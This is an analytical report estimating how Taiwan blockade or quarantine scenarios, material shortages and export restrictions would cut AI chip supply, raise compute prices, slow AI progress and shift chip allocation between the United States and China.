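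Extra production would close the gap slowly. If factories returned to their expected output and then produced 10% more than that, they would need about 14 months to replace the chips lost in a three-month cut. Even a 10% increase would be difficult while TSMC's lines are full.

Chip retirements would matter only in a long supply cut. If every chip failed after three years, a year without deliveries would remove roughly another 15% of the original 40 million chips, because all those installed before 2025 would have reached that age. If chips last six years, almost none would be lost. Owners would also have a strong reason to keep old chips running, even ones that normally use too much electricity to be worthwhile.

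### Two weeks of inspections

A two-week customs inspection campaign would probably have no measurable effect on computing power if most ships filed their declarations. Finished accelerators would still leave by plane, and gas tankers would still arrive.

If China also stopped flights, deliveries of accelerators would fall within days. Server factories would run short over the following weeks, and some data centres would open about two weeks late. At the worst point, compute would be about 3% below trend. Most of that loss would disappear once airlines had carried the backlog, because accelerator production would have continued.

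Losing electricity is the serious danger. If every gas tanker stayed away, Taiwan's 11 days of stored gas would run out just before the two-week campaign ended. An uncontrolled blackout that ruined all the wafers in production could then cause a delivery gap of more than six months, with a shortfall of about 35%. Taiwan would almost certainly ration electricity before letting that happen, so these figures are an upper limit.

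### Three months without a key material

Suppose chip factories run out of tungsten hexafluoride gas and go without it for three months. A factory with 90 days of stock would keep running for that long after its supplier stopped. Wafers already past the tungsten steps could then continue through the rest of production and packaging for another four or five months, so accelerator deliveries would not fall until seven or eight months after the supplier stopped. Data centres would notice a month or two later. The gas might be available again by then, but there would already be a gap in the production line.

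The loss would depend on how much of the gas was missing. If only the Japanese producers' quarter of world supply disappeared, and accelerator makers lost the same share as everyone else, compute would end up about 5% below trend. Accelerator makers could probably outbid producers of cheaper chips, which would reduce the loss. If the shortage stopped all Taiwanese production, the loss would be 19%.

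### A year of restricted exports

The effect of an export restriction depends on whether it applies to one group of buyers or to everyone. A licence rule aimed at one country doesn't reduce the number of chips in the world. If the country's compute had been doubling every nine months and it lost 90% of its new chips, it would be 54% below its own trend after a year. If it had been buying a tenth of the world's supply, the chips it lost could put other buyers about 6% above their trend.

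China is roughly that size. It has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A restriction aimed at the United States would be very different, because buyers elsewhere couldn't quickly find the buildings and electricity for that many extra chips.

If controls on flights out of Taiwan stopped exports to every foreign buyer for a year, the whole world would face the 54% shortfall. Unlike in a materials shortage, factories could in principle keep making accelerators and store them. But TSMC would be unlikely to produce for a year without delivering, and Nvidia and its customers would be unlikely to keep paying. If the restriction ended after a month or two, the stored chips could be delivered quickly, but a year-long restriction would probably reduce production as well.

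The table below gives rough timing for each case, estimated from the production times above. The last two rows assume the more serious version of each case.

| Effect | Two weeks without flights | Three months without a material | A year without exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator deliveries fall | Within days | 7–8 months after the supplier stops | Within days |
| Data centres open late | After 1–3 months | After 8–11 months | After 1–3 months |
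| New large training runs slip | By up to two weeks | By up to three months | By up to a year |
| AI services become scarcer | Briefly, if at all | Possibly on the news; mainly after 8–11 months | Within months |

The delay between delivery and use has varied. In May 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, reported that installation took about three months. By late 2025 the delay was down to weeks, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also allows for a delay between Nvidia recording a sale and OpenAI being able to use the chips. Developers that rent from a fast installer would feel a shortage sooner because fewer chips would be waiting to be installed.

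### What would AI services cost?

If political pressure cut the supply of AI chips, the price of renting them would probably rise before computing power fell below trend. Rental prices rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May even without such a cut, Epoch AI estimates, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity.

If customers' total spending on compute stayed on its expected path, a 19% shortfall would make each unit of compute about 23% more expensive than planned, and a 54% shortfall would make it about 2.2 times as expensive. The true increase could be larger, because businesses that rely on AI may pay much more before they stop using it. Long contracts would protect some customers for a while.

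Demand for computing power would keep growing during the cut. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing about 3.4-fold a year while demand is growing about tenfold. The demand figure is much less certain, since it comes partly from Google's published token counts and from extrapolating heavy use at companies such as Apple and Meta to all the world's software engineers.

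Epoch AI estimated supply by modelling how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, and adjusting the results using 111 tests on real hardware. Those two chips made up about 40% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. They could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second when each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million when it contained 128,000.

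This 40-fold difference means a shortage would affect AI agents more than short questions. An agent working on a large program has to keep much of the code and its own earlier steps in its context, so each answer uses far more memory and compute. Providers could charge more for such work, or reduce how much of it each subscriber can do at the same price.

Quotas would probably be the first change most users noticed. Anthropic has already reduced its limits during busy hours and encouraged people to use its models at quieter times, while the major providers' usual monthly subscription prices have stayed much the same. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* notes that developers see rate limits and blocked third-party tools as signs of scarce compute.

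### Training new models or serving users

A developer short of compute has to decide how to divide it between customers and research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A company that planned the same split but got 19% less compute than expected would have to cut its research compute by 37% to serve every customer as planned. With a 54% shortfall, it couldn't serve all the expected customers even if it stopped research.

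Revenue from customers pays for more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so turning customers away would be very expensive. But a company that stopped research could lose its customers to a competitor's better model a few months later. When Alibaba's Qwen team was short of chips, serving customers took most of its compute, and other companies would face pressure to do the same.

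The leading developers have some room to avoid this choice. The five with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used only 10% to 15%, so they could rent more from other owners if they were willing to pay. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal required no new chips, but xAI gave up capacity it could have used itself.

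This room is shrinking because OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding faster than the industry as a whole. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples, which brings their share to about 80% within five years. A cut in world supply would then reduce their compute by nearly the same percentage as the total.

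A supply cut wouldn't prevent developers from repeating their largest training runs. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 940 septillion operations (a septillion is 1 followed by 24 zeros), according to an estimate reported by Our World in Data. That is the highest published estimate for any model. A million H100 equivalents running at 40% of peak speed could perform that many operations in about two weeks. The world already has about 40 million H100 equivalents, though few sites could use a million of them to train one model.

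A developer could even train a larger model without new chips by doing fewer experiments. A company that normally uses 10% of its research compute for final training runs could make those runs 4.3 times larger by raising that share to 43%. Training compute for notable models has grown by about that much per year, on average, since 2010. But the company would have to cut its experiments by more than a third, which could make the model after that one worse.

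Without new chips, developers would find it harder to build larger data centres. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If chip deliveries stopped for a year, sites under construction would open with fewer accelerators or have to take some from elsewhere. Developers could train a model for longer on existing clusters or split the work between several sites, but splitting it requires fast connections and more engineering.

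### How much would AI progress slow?

The most detailed published estimate uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon at 50% reliability for software tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, relate this growth to compute. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. They also assume that researchers improve those methods by running experiments, which also require compute, and that new improvements can get harder to find. In the long run, their efficiency then grows in proportion to growth in experimental compute.

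Since both the time horizon and total research compute grew exponentially over the period, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates must be proportional. Halving compute growth would therefore halve growth in the time horizon, or reduce it by about 45% if companies kept hiring researchers at the same pace.

They tested part of this theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, which come in several sizes built with nearly the same methods. A straight-line relationship between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training data. But the test covered only two model families, and the gains seemed to level off slightly at the largest sizes.

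Whitfill and colleagues then applied the method to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Both delays would be longer if larger models bring diminishing returns.

Those delays are estimates for a lasting slowdown, so they shouldn't be used to predict the effect of a temporary cut in supply. A better guide is the paper's estimate that, with the same methods, 1% less training compute shortens the time horizon by about 0.45%. If researchers kept improving their methods at the usual pace, a 19% shortfall would make the time horizon about 9% shorter than expected, and a 54% shortfall would make it about 30% shorter.

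They probably couldn't, because they would have less compute for experiments. If their progress slowed as much as the long-run theory predicts, the reductions would be about 17% and 50%. A three-month cut would probably end before the full effect appeared. In either case, the time horizon would start growing again when compute did.

The theory could be wrong to rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware. If AI can find better methods with few experiments, a chip shortage will slow progress less than Whitfill and colleagues expect. But if AI systems doing research still have to wait for experiments to run, the shortage will matter about as much as they expect.

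Recent experience doesn't settle whether progress depends less on compute than the theory implies. Growth in new global compute fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year afterwards, yet Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen faster since developers introduced reasoning models in late 2024. But compute growth at the leading companies didn't slow. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so the improvement could have come from compute as well as new methods.

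### Could efficiency make up the difference?

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given training result about 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a developer with the same chips could achieve much more after a year-long cut than before it, but would still be behind the expected trend, which already included those improvements. To make up for the missing chips, efficiency would have to improve roughly eightfold a year in either the three-month or the twelve-month example. The 3.5-fold estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 2 to 37.

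If the chip supply were cut, efficiency gains in serving users would help less than they might seem to. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The extra growth came from newer chips that are better suited to the work, so developers couldn't get it from the accelerators they already had.

Better software would get more output from existing chips, but providers already use some of the best techniques. Epoch AI thinks most major providers probably already use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several words ahead and the large model checks them all at once. This can raise total output by 60% to 100%. Epoch AI also found that serving software reached only about 30% of the chips' peak memory speed in tests. That leaves room for improvement, although some of the gap comes from chips waiting for data from one another.

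During a shortage, providers could save computing power more quickly by moving ordinary questions to smaller models and reserving the largest ones for work such as programming, where customers will pay more. Smaller models are improving so fast that Epoch AI expects them to match today's best models soon, at a lower cost. Many users would notice little change in quality, but they would wait longer for the next leading model.

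## Which supplies could replace the lost chips, and who would get them?

Factories elsewhere could not replace Taiwan's accelerators within a year. TSMC already makes processors for Nvidia in Arizona, but it flies them to Taiwan for packaging, and the American plants meant to take over that step won't open before 2028. Samsung makes at least one AI chip for Nvidia, but moving most designs there from TSMC would take a year or more.

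The remaining accelerators would go mostly to companies that had booked and paid for capacity in advance. Small labs, universities and countries without a chip industry would probably wait longest, unless a government changed who was supplied first.

### What factories outside Taiwan can make

| Factory | Newest process | State in December 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona factory | 4 nm | Volume production since late 2024 | None announced |
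| TSMC, second Arizona factory | 3 nm | Installing machines | Volume production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, third Arizona factory | 2 nm and below | Under construction | Machines from September 2027, production by 2030 |
| TSMC, Japan | 12 nm | Makes older kinds of chip | 3 nm production at a second factory in 2028 |
| Samsung, South Korea and Texas | 2 nm | Makes a 4 nm AI chip for Nvidia; 2 nm production has begun in Texas | Tesla's AI5 chip in Texas |
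| Intel, Arizona | 18A, a rival to 2 nm | Makes mostly Intel's own processors | More outside customers |

TSMC's first Arizona factory has yields (the share of chips that work) comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Much of its output goes to Apple, which expects to get more than 100 million chips from the factory in 2026 (AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026)).

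If those chips measure 50 to 100 square millimetres each, Apple uses roughly 7,000 to 14,000 wafers a month. The same wafers could hold the processors for a tenth to a fifth of the computing power that AI developers expect to add each month. This rough calculation suggests that Arizona could make a useful number of processors in an emergency if Apple gave up those wafers and someone could package the processors.

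A new chip factory adds no supply until its machines are working. TSMC finished the structure of its second Arizona factory in 2025, but expects to start selling chips from it about two years later. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) explains that testing the production lines and increasing output can take up to a year after the machines arrive. TSMC has already moved the opening forward from 2028 at the request of American customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026), so it may not be able to shorten the schedule much further.

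*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the third factory should receive its first machines in September 2027. If it then progresses as fast as the second, it could start production in late 2028, though TSMC promises production only by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on a fifth factory on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

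TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. On its October earnings call, C. C. Wei said the company would build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants there over the next few years and five or six abroad, according to 张's transcript. Two of the new plants in Tainan will make 3 nm chips, one from early 2027 and the other from early 2028. Overseas factories will provide more chips in a crisis, but the world may depend on Taiwan nearly as much in 2028 as it does now.

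Samsung is the most promising alternative to TSMC. *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (TechSpot) cites a Nikkei Asia report that Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD and BYD have placed orders or are negotiating. Samsung's factory in Taylor, Texas, began production ahead of schedule in September, helped by a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla (Farooqui, 2026, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*). But *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware) notes that Samsung has had trouble with yields, and a low yield means fewer working chips per wafer.

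Intel has made chips on its 18A process in Arizona since late 2025. It could be important in a long interruption because its American factories don't depend on TSMC, but it has little experience making large accelerators for other companies.

### Can an accelerator be finished without Taiwan?

American factories still seem unable to supply the leading American accelerators without Taiwan. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported in July that the new chips still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) found that this was true of every Blackwell processor made in Arizona. Restrictions on flights could therefore stop American-made processors from becoming usable accelerators.

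Some AI chips are made without Taiwan. Samsung is mass-producing Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX on its 4 nm process, according to *Samsung Foundry begins full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip* (Shaik, 2026). Groq's designs keep data in memory on the processor, so they don't need HBM. They are good at answering users quickly but can't replace the GPUs that developers use for training. Their servers may also still contain Taiwanese parts. Huawei makes accelerators without Taiwan too, but far too few to replace the lost supply.

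Even South Korean memory can depend on a chip made in Taiwan. TSMC makes the bottom chip in SK Hynix's HBM4 stacks, which Nvidia uses in its Rubin accelerators. Samsung makes its own bottom chips, so it could keep supplying complete stacks if TSMC's factories stopped.

Companies are building the missing packaging plants, but slowly. TSMC began early work on its first one in Arizona in 2026. The American packaging company Amkor is building another nearby and expects to start production there in early 2028. Amkor said in September that customers had committed to more production space than the 33,000 square metres in the first phase. It plans to add another 60,000 square metres, but construction won't start until late 2027 and will finish by the end of 2029.

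The Next Web's *Amkor is taking its Arizona chip packaging campus to $12bn* reports that Amkor previously named Apple, Nvidia and TSMC as customers for the site but has named none for the second phase. It also suggests that the schedule is uncertain.

Amkor, Samsung and Intel have packaging lines outside Taiwan and could take some work in an emergency. But they couldn't simply accept any processor TSMC made, because the wiring layer and base have to match the processor's thousands of tiny contacts, and heat can warp a large package enough to break those contacts. Wei said TSMC was the only company mass-producing packages five times as large as the biggest area a chipmaking machine can print at once. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Nvidia's decision to fly processors across the Pacific suggests it had no ready substitute.

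### Why moving a design takes a year or more

A processor design specifies the exact shape and position of billions of transistors and wires, drawn to fit one foundry's manufacturing process. Samsung's and Intel's transistors have different sizes and electrical properties from TSMC's. To move a chip to another foundry, engineers can keep most of its logic, but they have to lay it out again using the new foundry's building blocks, then check that signals still arrive on time and the chip doesn't overheat. They also need new versions, often from outside suppliers, of the circuits that connect the chip to memory and other chips.

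Redrawing and checking the design would probably take six to 12 months. The foundry would then make a new set of masks, the patterned plates that shape each layer, and spend three to four months producing the first wafers. Packaging and testing those chips would take about two months. If they worked, the first large batch would take another five to seven months. The whole move would take roughly 16 to 25 months, and a serious fault in the first chips could add several more.

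Designing a chip for two foundries at once is quicker than moving a finished design to another foundry, but it still takes a lot of work. In October 2025, Tesla said that both TSMC and Samsung would make its AI5 chip for self-driving systems. It had earlier named only TSMC. Samsung's version reached tape-out, when designers send the finished layout to the factory, several months after TSMC's, according to Shilov (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*. Samsung's version is meant for the company's 2 nm line in Texas (Nam (2026), in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*).

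OpenAI is considering a similar arrangement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* suggests that OpenAI may need both foundries because it wants so many chips. Companies that use two foundries to get more capacity would also be better protected from a political interruption.

Moving between two TSMC factories that use the same process is much easier, though the customer still has to test its design on the new line. A single factory can also make different products on the same process. TSMC's first Arizona factory, for example, makes both Apple and Nvidia processors. Switching to a different process is harder, though TSMC is converting some 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to support 3 nm production. Martin and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they write that a factory built for one leading-edge product can't readily switch to another.

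### Would a stockpile help?

Chip companies hold enough finished goods to cover weeks, not a year. In January 2026, Nvidia held about seven weeks' worth of finished chips, measured against that quarter's cost of sales, and some of them were probably H200s intended for China. TSMC had 82 days of inventory in the third quarter of 2026, down five days because it was shipping more wafers. Most of that stock is normal work in progress, and much of it would be stuck in Taiwan during an interruption.

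Accelerators are expensive to stockpile because newer ones quickly replace them. H100 rental prices fell by more than half in two years, or about 30% a year. A reserve of one million H200s would cost $27 billion at $27,000 each. If their value fell at the same rate, the owner would lose about $8 billion in the first year, before paying for storage or interest. The reserve would replace only the computing power the world adds in about nine days.

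Developers also have little reason to store accelerators that a data centre could run. A developer that installs its extra chips immediately can use them before and during an interruption. Storage makes more sense for a company that lacks electricity or a finished building, as Microsoft did in 2025.

A die bank, a stock of finished but unpackaged processors, would be much cheaper to keep. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest processor dies. If two-thirds of them work and each accelerator needs two, one wafer supplies 20 accelerators. Processors for a million accelerators would therefore take 50,000 wafers, which would cost about $1 billion at $20,000 each. The processors wouldn't be usable without memory and packaging, so a die bank in Arizona would be of limited help before 2028. TSMC, which already can't fill its orders, would also have to find the capacity to make the extra wafers.

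Huawei has shown that a die bank, a stock of unpackaged chips, can work. CSIS estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC through intermediaries, enough for about a million Ascend 910C accelerators. Huawei could package these dies after TSMC stopped supplying it, although it also needed a stock of memory chips.

No government appears to hold a large reserve of unused accelerators. Governments have been more interested in storing materials than chips. In February 2026, the United States announced Project Vault, a roughly $12 billion reserve of critical minerals, which don't become obsolete as chips do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in November 2025 that governments could build a "strategic national reserve of computing power". If such a reserve consisted of working data centres, a government could rent them out in normal times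 and reassign them in an emergency.

### Who got chips in earlier shortages?

Carmakers lost their place in the queue for chips when they cancelled orders after car sales collapsed in spring 2020. Foundries gave the capacity to makers of phones and computers, so when car sales recovered sooner than expected, the carmakers had to wait. The shortage cost them an estimated $210 billion in sales in 2021.

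In January 2021, American, German and Japanese officials asked Taiwan to help relieve a shortage of car chips. TSMC raised its output of the small control chips used in cars by about 60% that year, but new wafers took months to make, and car factories still had to stop production. Governments can change which customers get manufacturing capacity, but they can't make production much faster.

AI developers faced their own shortage in 2023 and 2024, when Nvidia couldn't make enough H100s. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and avoided sending them to data centres that weren't ready. Large buyers still got most of the chips. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000.

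Nvidia also supplied smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which had no competing accelerators. A seller may not want a few giant customers to take everything, so a small developer could get more chips than its size suggests if it has a contract with a cloud company the seller wants to supply. Some start-ups got access through investors instead. In 2023, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross set up a cluster of 2,512 H100s for companies they had funded.

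### Who would be served first next time?

Large companies have since bought better places in the queue. Nvidia will pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand packaging and testing in Arizona, according to *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026). TSMC and Amkor signed a separate 10-year agreement in June, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). Much of the replacement capacity is therefore committed to specific companies before construction is finished.

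TSMC plans its factories with its customers and its customers' customers. It has sent teams to American data centres to check construction and electricity supply. In a shortage, it would already know which buyers could install chips immediately, and this would favour the largest cloud companies.

A contract or prepayment can't guarantee delivery if the chips don't exist. QatarEnergy suspended its gas contracts after the attacks of March 2026, and chipmakers could try to do the same if a government order or a blackout stopped them from delivering. The buyer would keep its place in the queue and perhaps get some money back.

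Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to renew periodically, the American government can require American companies to fill certain orders first if national defence needs them. This could redirect output from factories in Arizona or Texas, but it gives the government no direct power over TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The European Union has a narrower power to impose priority orders, during a declared chip crisis, on factories that have received certain benefits under its Chips Act, but few of those factories make anything an AI developer could use.

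A priority order for the military or a hospital system would leave fewer chips for everyone else. The January 2026 rule on sales to China already requires exporters to show that the sales won't make American customers wait longer. In a severe shortage, Washington could extend that condition to other countries that already need licences, such as the Gulf states.

Countries that supply chipmaking equipment, materials or memory could bargain for accelerators. Japan could offer photoresist, which is needed to make them, and South Korea could offer high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Brazil or Kenya would mostly have to rely on foreign cloud companies, which might serve customers in their own countries first.

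Universities are in a similar position to small countries. In 2024, Princeton bought 300 H100s for an AI research programme, while Meta planned to have 350,000 by the end of the year. Chips a university already owns would keep working, but researchers who rent by the hour would face higher prices and fewer free machines. A small lab with a fixed contract would face these problems later, when it needed to renew or expand.

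If China were selectively blocking exports from Taiwan, prepaying TSMC wouldn't help American buyers, because the obstacle would be Chinese clearance.

### RAND's exercise and what has changed since

In a RAND exercise published in March 2023, Martin and colleagues tested how American officials and companies might respond to this kind of restriction. They divided the players into teams representing the executive branch, Congress and industry. In the opening scenario, set in 2025, China inspected air and sea cargo without greatly slowing trade, but banned exports of high-end chips to the United States.

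The scenario then split into two versions. In one, Taiwan agreed to unify with China, which took over Taiwan's factories. Industry players wanted to keep buying from them, while government players wanted to restrict business with them. In the other version, Taiwan refused, and the supply of its most advanced chips almost disappeared. The researchers had ruled out going to war, so the players could either stop supporting Taiwan's resistance so that production could resume, or accept years of lower output while building factories elsewhere.

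Players suggested stockpiles and recycling, but the researchers thought neither was likely to work. Chips were so scarce that even industry players wanted the government to allocate American production. Martin and colleagues estimated that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build enough capacity to offset the loss of Taiwan's.

The exercise is better evidence of how unprepared people were than of what would happen. RAND staff decided China's and Taiwan's actions in advance, so no opposing team could bargain or back down. The warning of a possible depression was a judgement about the scenario and didn't come from an economic model. Most importantly, the second version assumed a near-total loss of advanced chips, which a mild customs quarantine would not cause.

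RAND finished the research in August 2022, before TSMC's first Arizona factory had opened. More than four years later, Arizona makes 4 nm chips in volume, but the United States and its allies still can't offset the loss of Taiwan's chips. The time elapsed is within RAND's range of two to five years, although nobody has been building as urgently as they would in an actual cutoff.

The two governments have also agreed to move more production. Under the January 2026 trade deal, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its plans, bringing them to $265 billion and 12 chip and packaging plants (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026)). At the December groundbreaking,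 President Trump put the total at $365 billion, but TSMC said it hadn't increased its investment again.

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible. TSMC's building plans make Cheng's view more plausible for this decade. They also give the United States an option that RAND's players didn't have. If it faced a long interruption in 2029, it could expand working factories instead of starting with empty land.

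### Would Chinese AI suffer less than American AI?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that losing Taiwan in an invasion would hurt Western AI more than Chinese AI. American companies do have more to lose, because almost all their accelerators depend on TSMC, while China has been forced to develop its own. But Chinese developers also rent Nvidia chips abroad and buy smuggled ones, and they would lose access to new chips from both sources.

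The result depends on whether one compares the compute each country loses or the compute it has left. The table assumes that the United States has 72% of the world's compute and China 10%, their shares since 2022. As in the earlier example of a year-long cut, it also assumes that the world has about 47 million H100-equivalents when deliveries fall and that American developers then lose 90% of their new compute. China's losses are much less certain, so the table shows three possibilities.

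| At the end of a year-long cut | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 85 million | 12 million | 7.2 times |
| China also loses 90% of new compute | 39 million | 5 million | 7.2 times |
| China loses half | 39 million | 8 million | 4.7 times |
| China loses none | 39 million | 12 million | 3.3 times |

American developers would lose far more computing power than Chinese developers in all three cases, and their lead would shrink if Chinese factories kept producing. But they would have more than three times as much even if China lost nothing. A longer interruption could narrow the gap further, especially if China solved its shortage of HBM.

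China probably couldn't replace the chips it lost by capturing TSMC's factories. Defense Priorities argues that the factories couldn't keep running without American and allied supplies. An invasion would therefore be more likely to remove Taiwan's output from the market than to give it to Chinese AI companies.

With lesser forms of pressure, which country loses more depends on the measure. A customs quarantine that let most ships and all planes through would hurt neither side much. A ban on exporting accelerators to American buyers would put the United States at the greatest disadvantage to China, since chips for mainland factories could still be shipped. If China withheld tungsten from foreign chipmakers, Chinese chipmakers would still have it, so American AI development would again be hurt more. American export licences have the opposite effect, because they reduce China's supply and leave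 more chips for everyone else.
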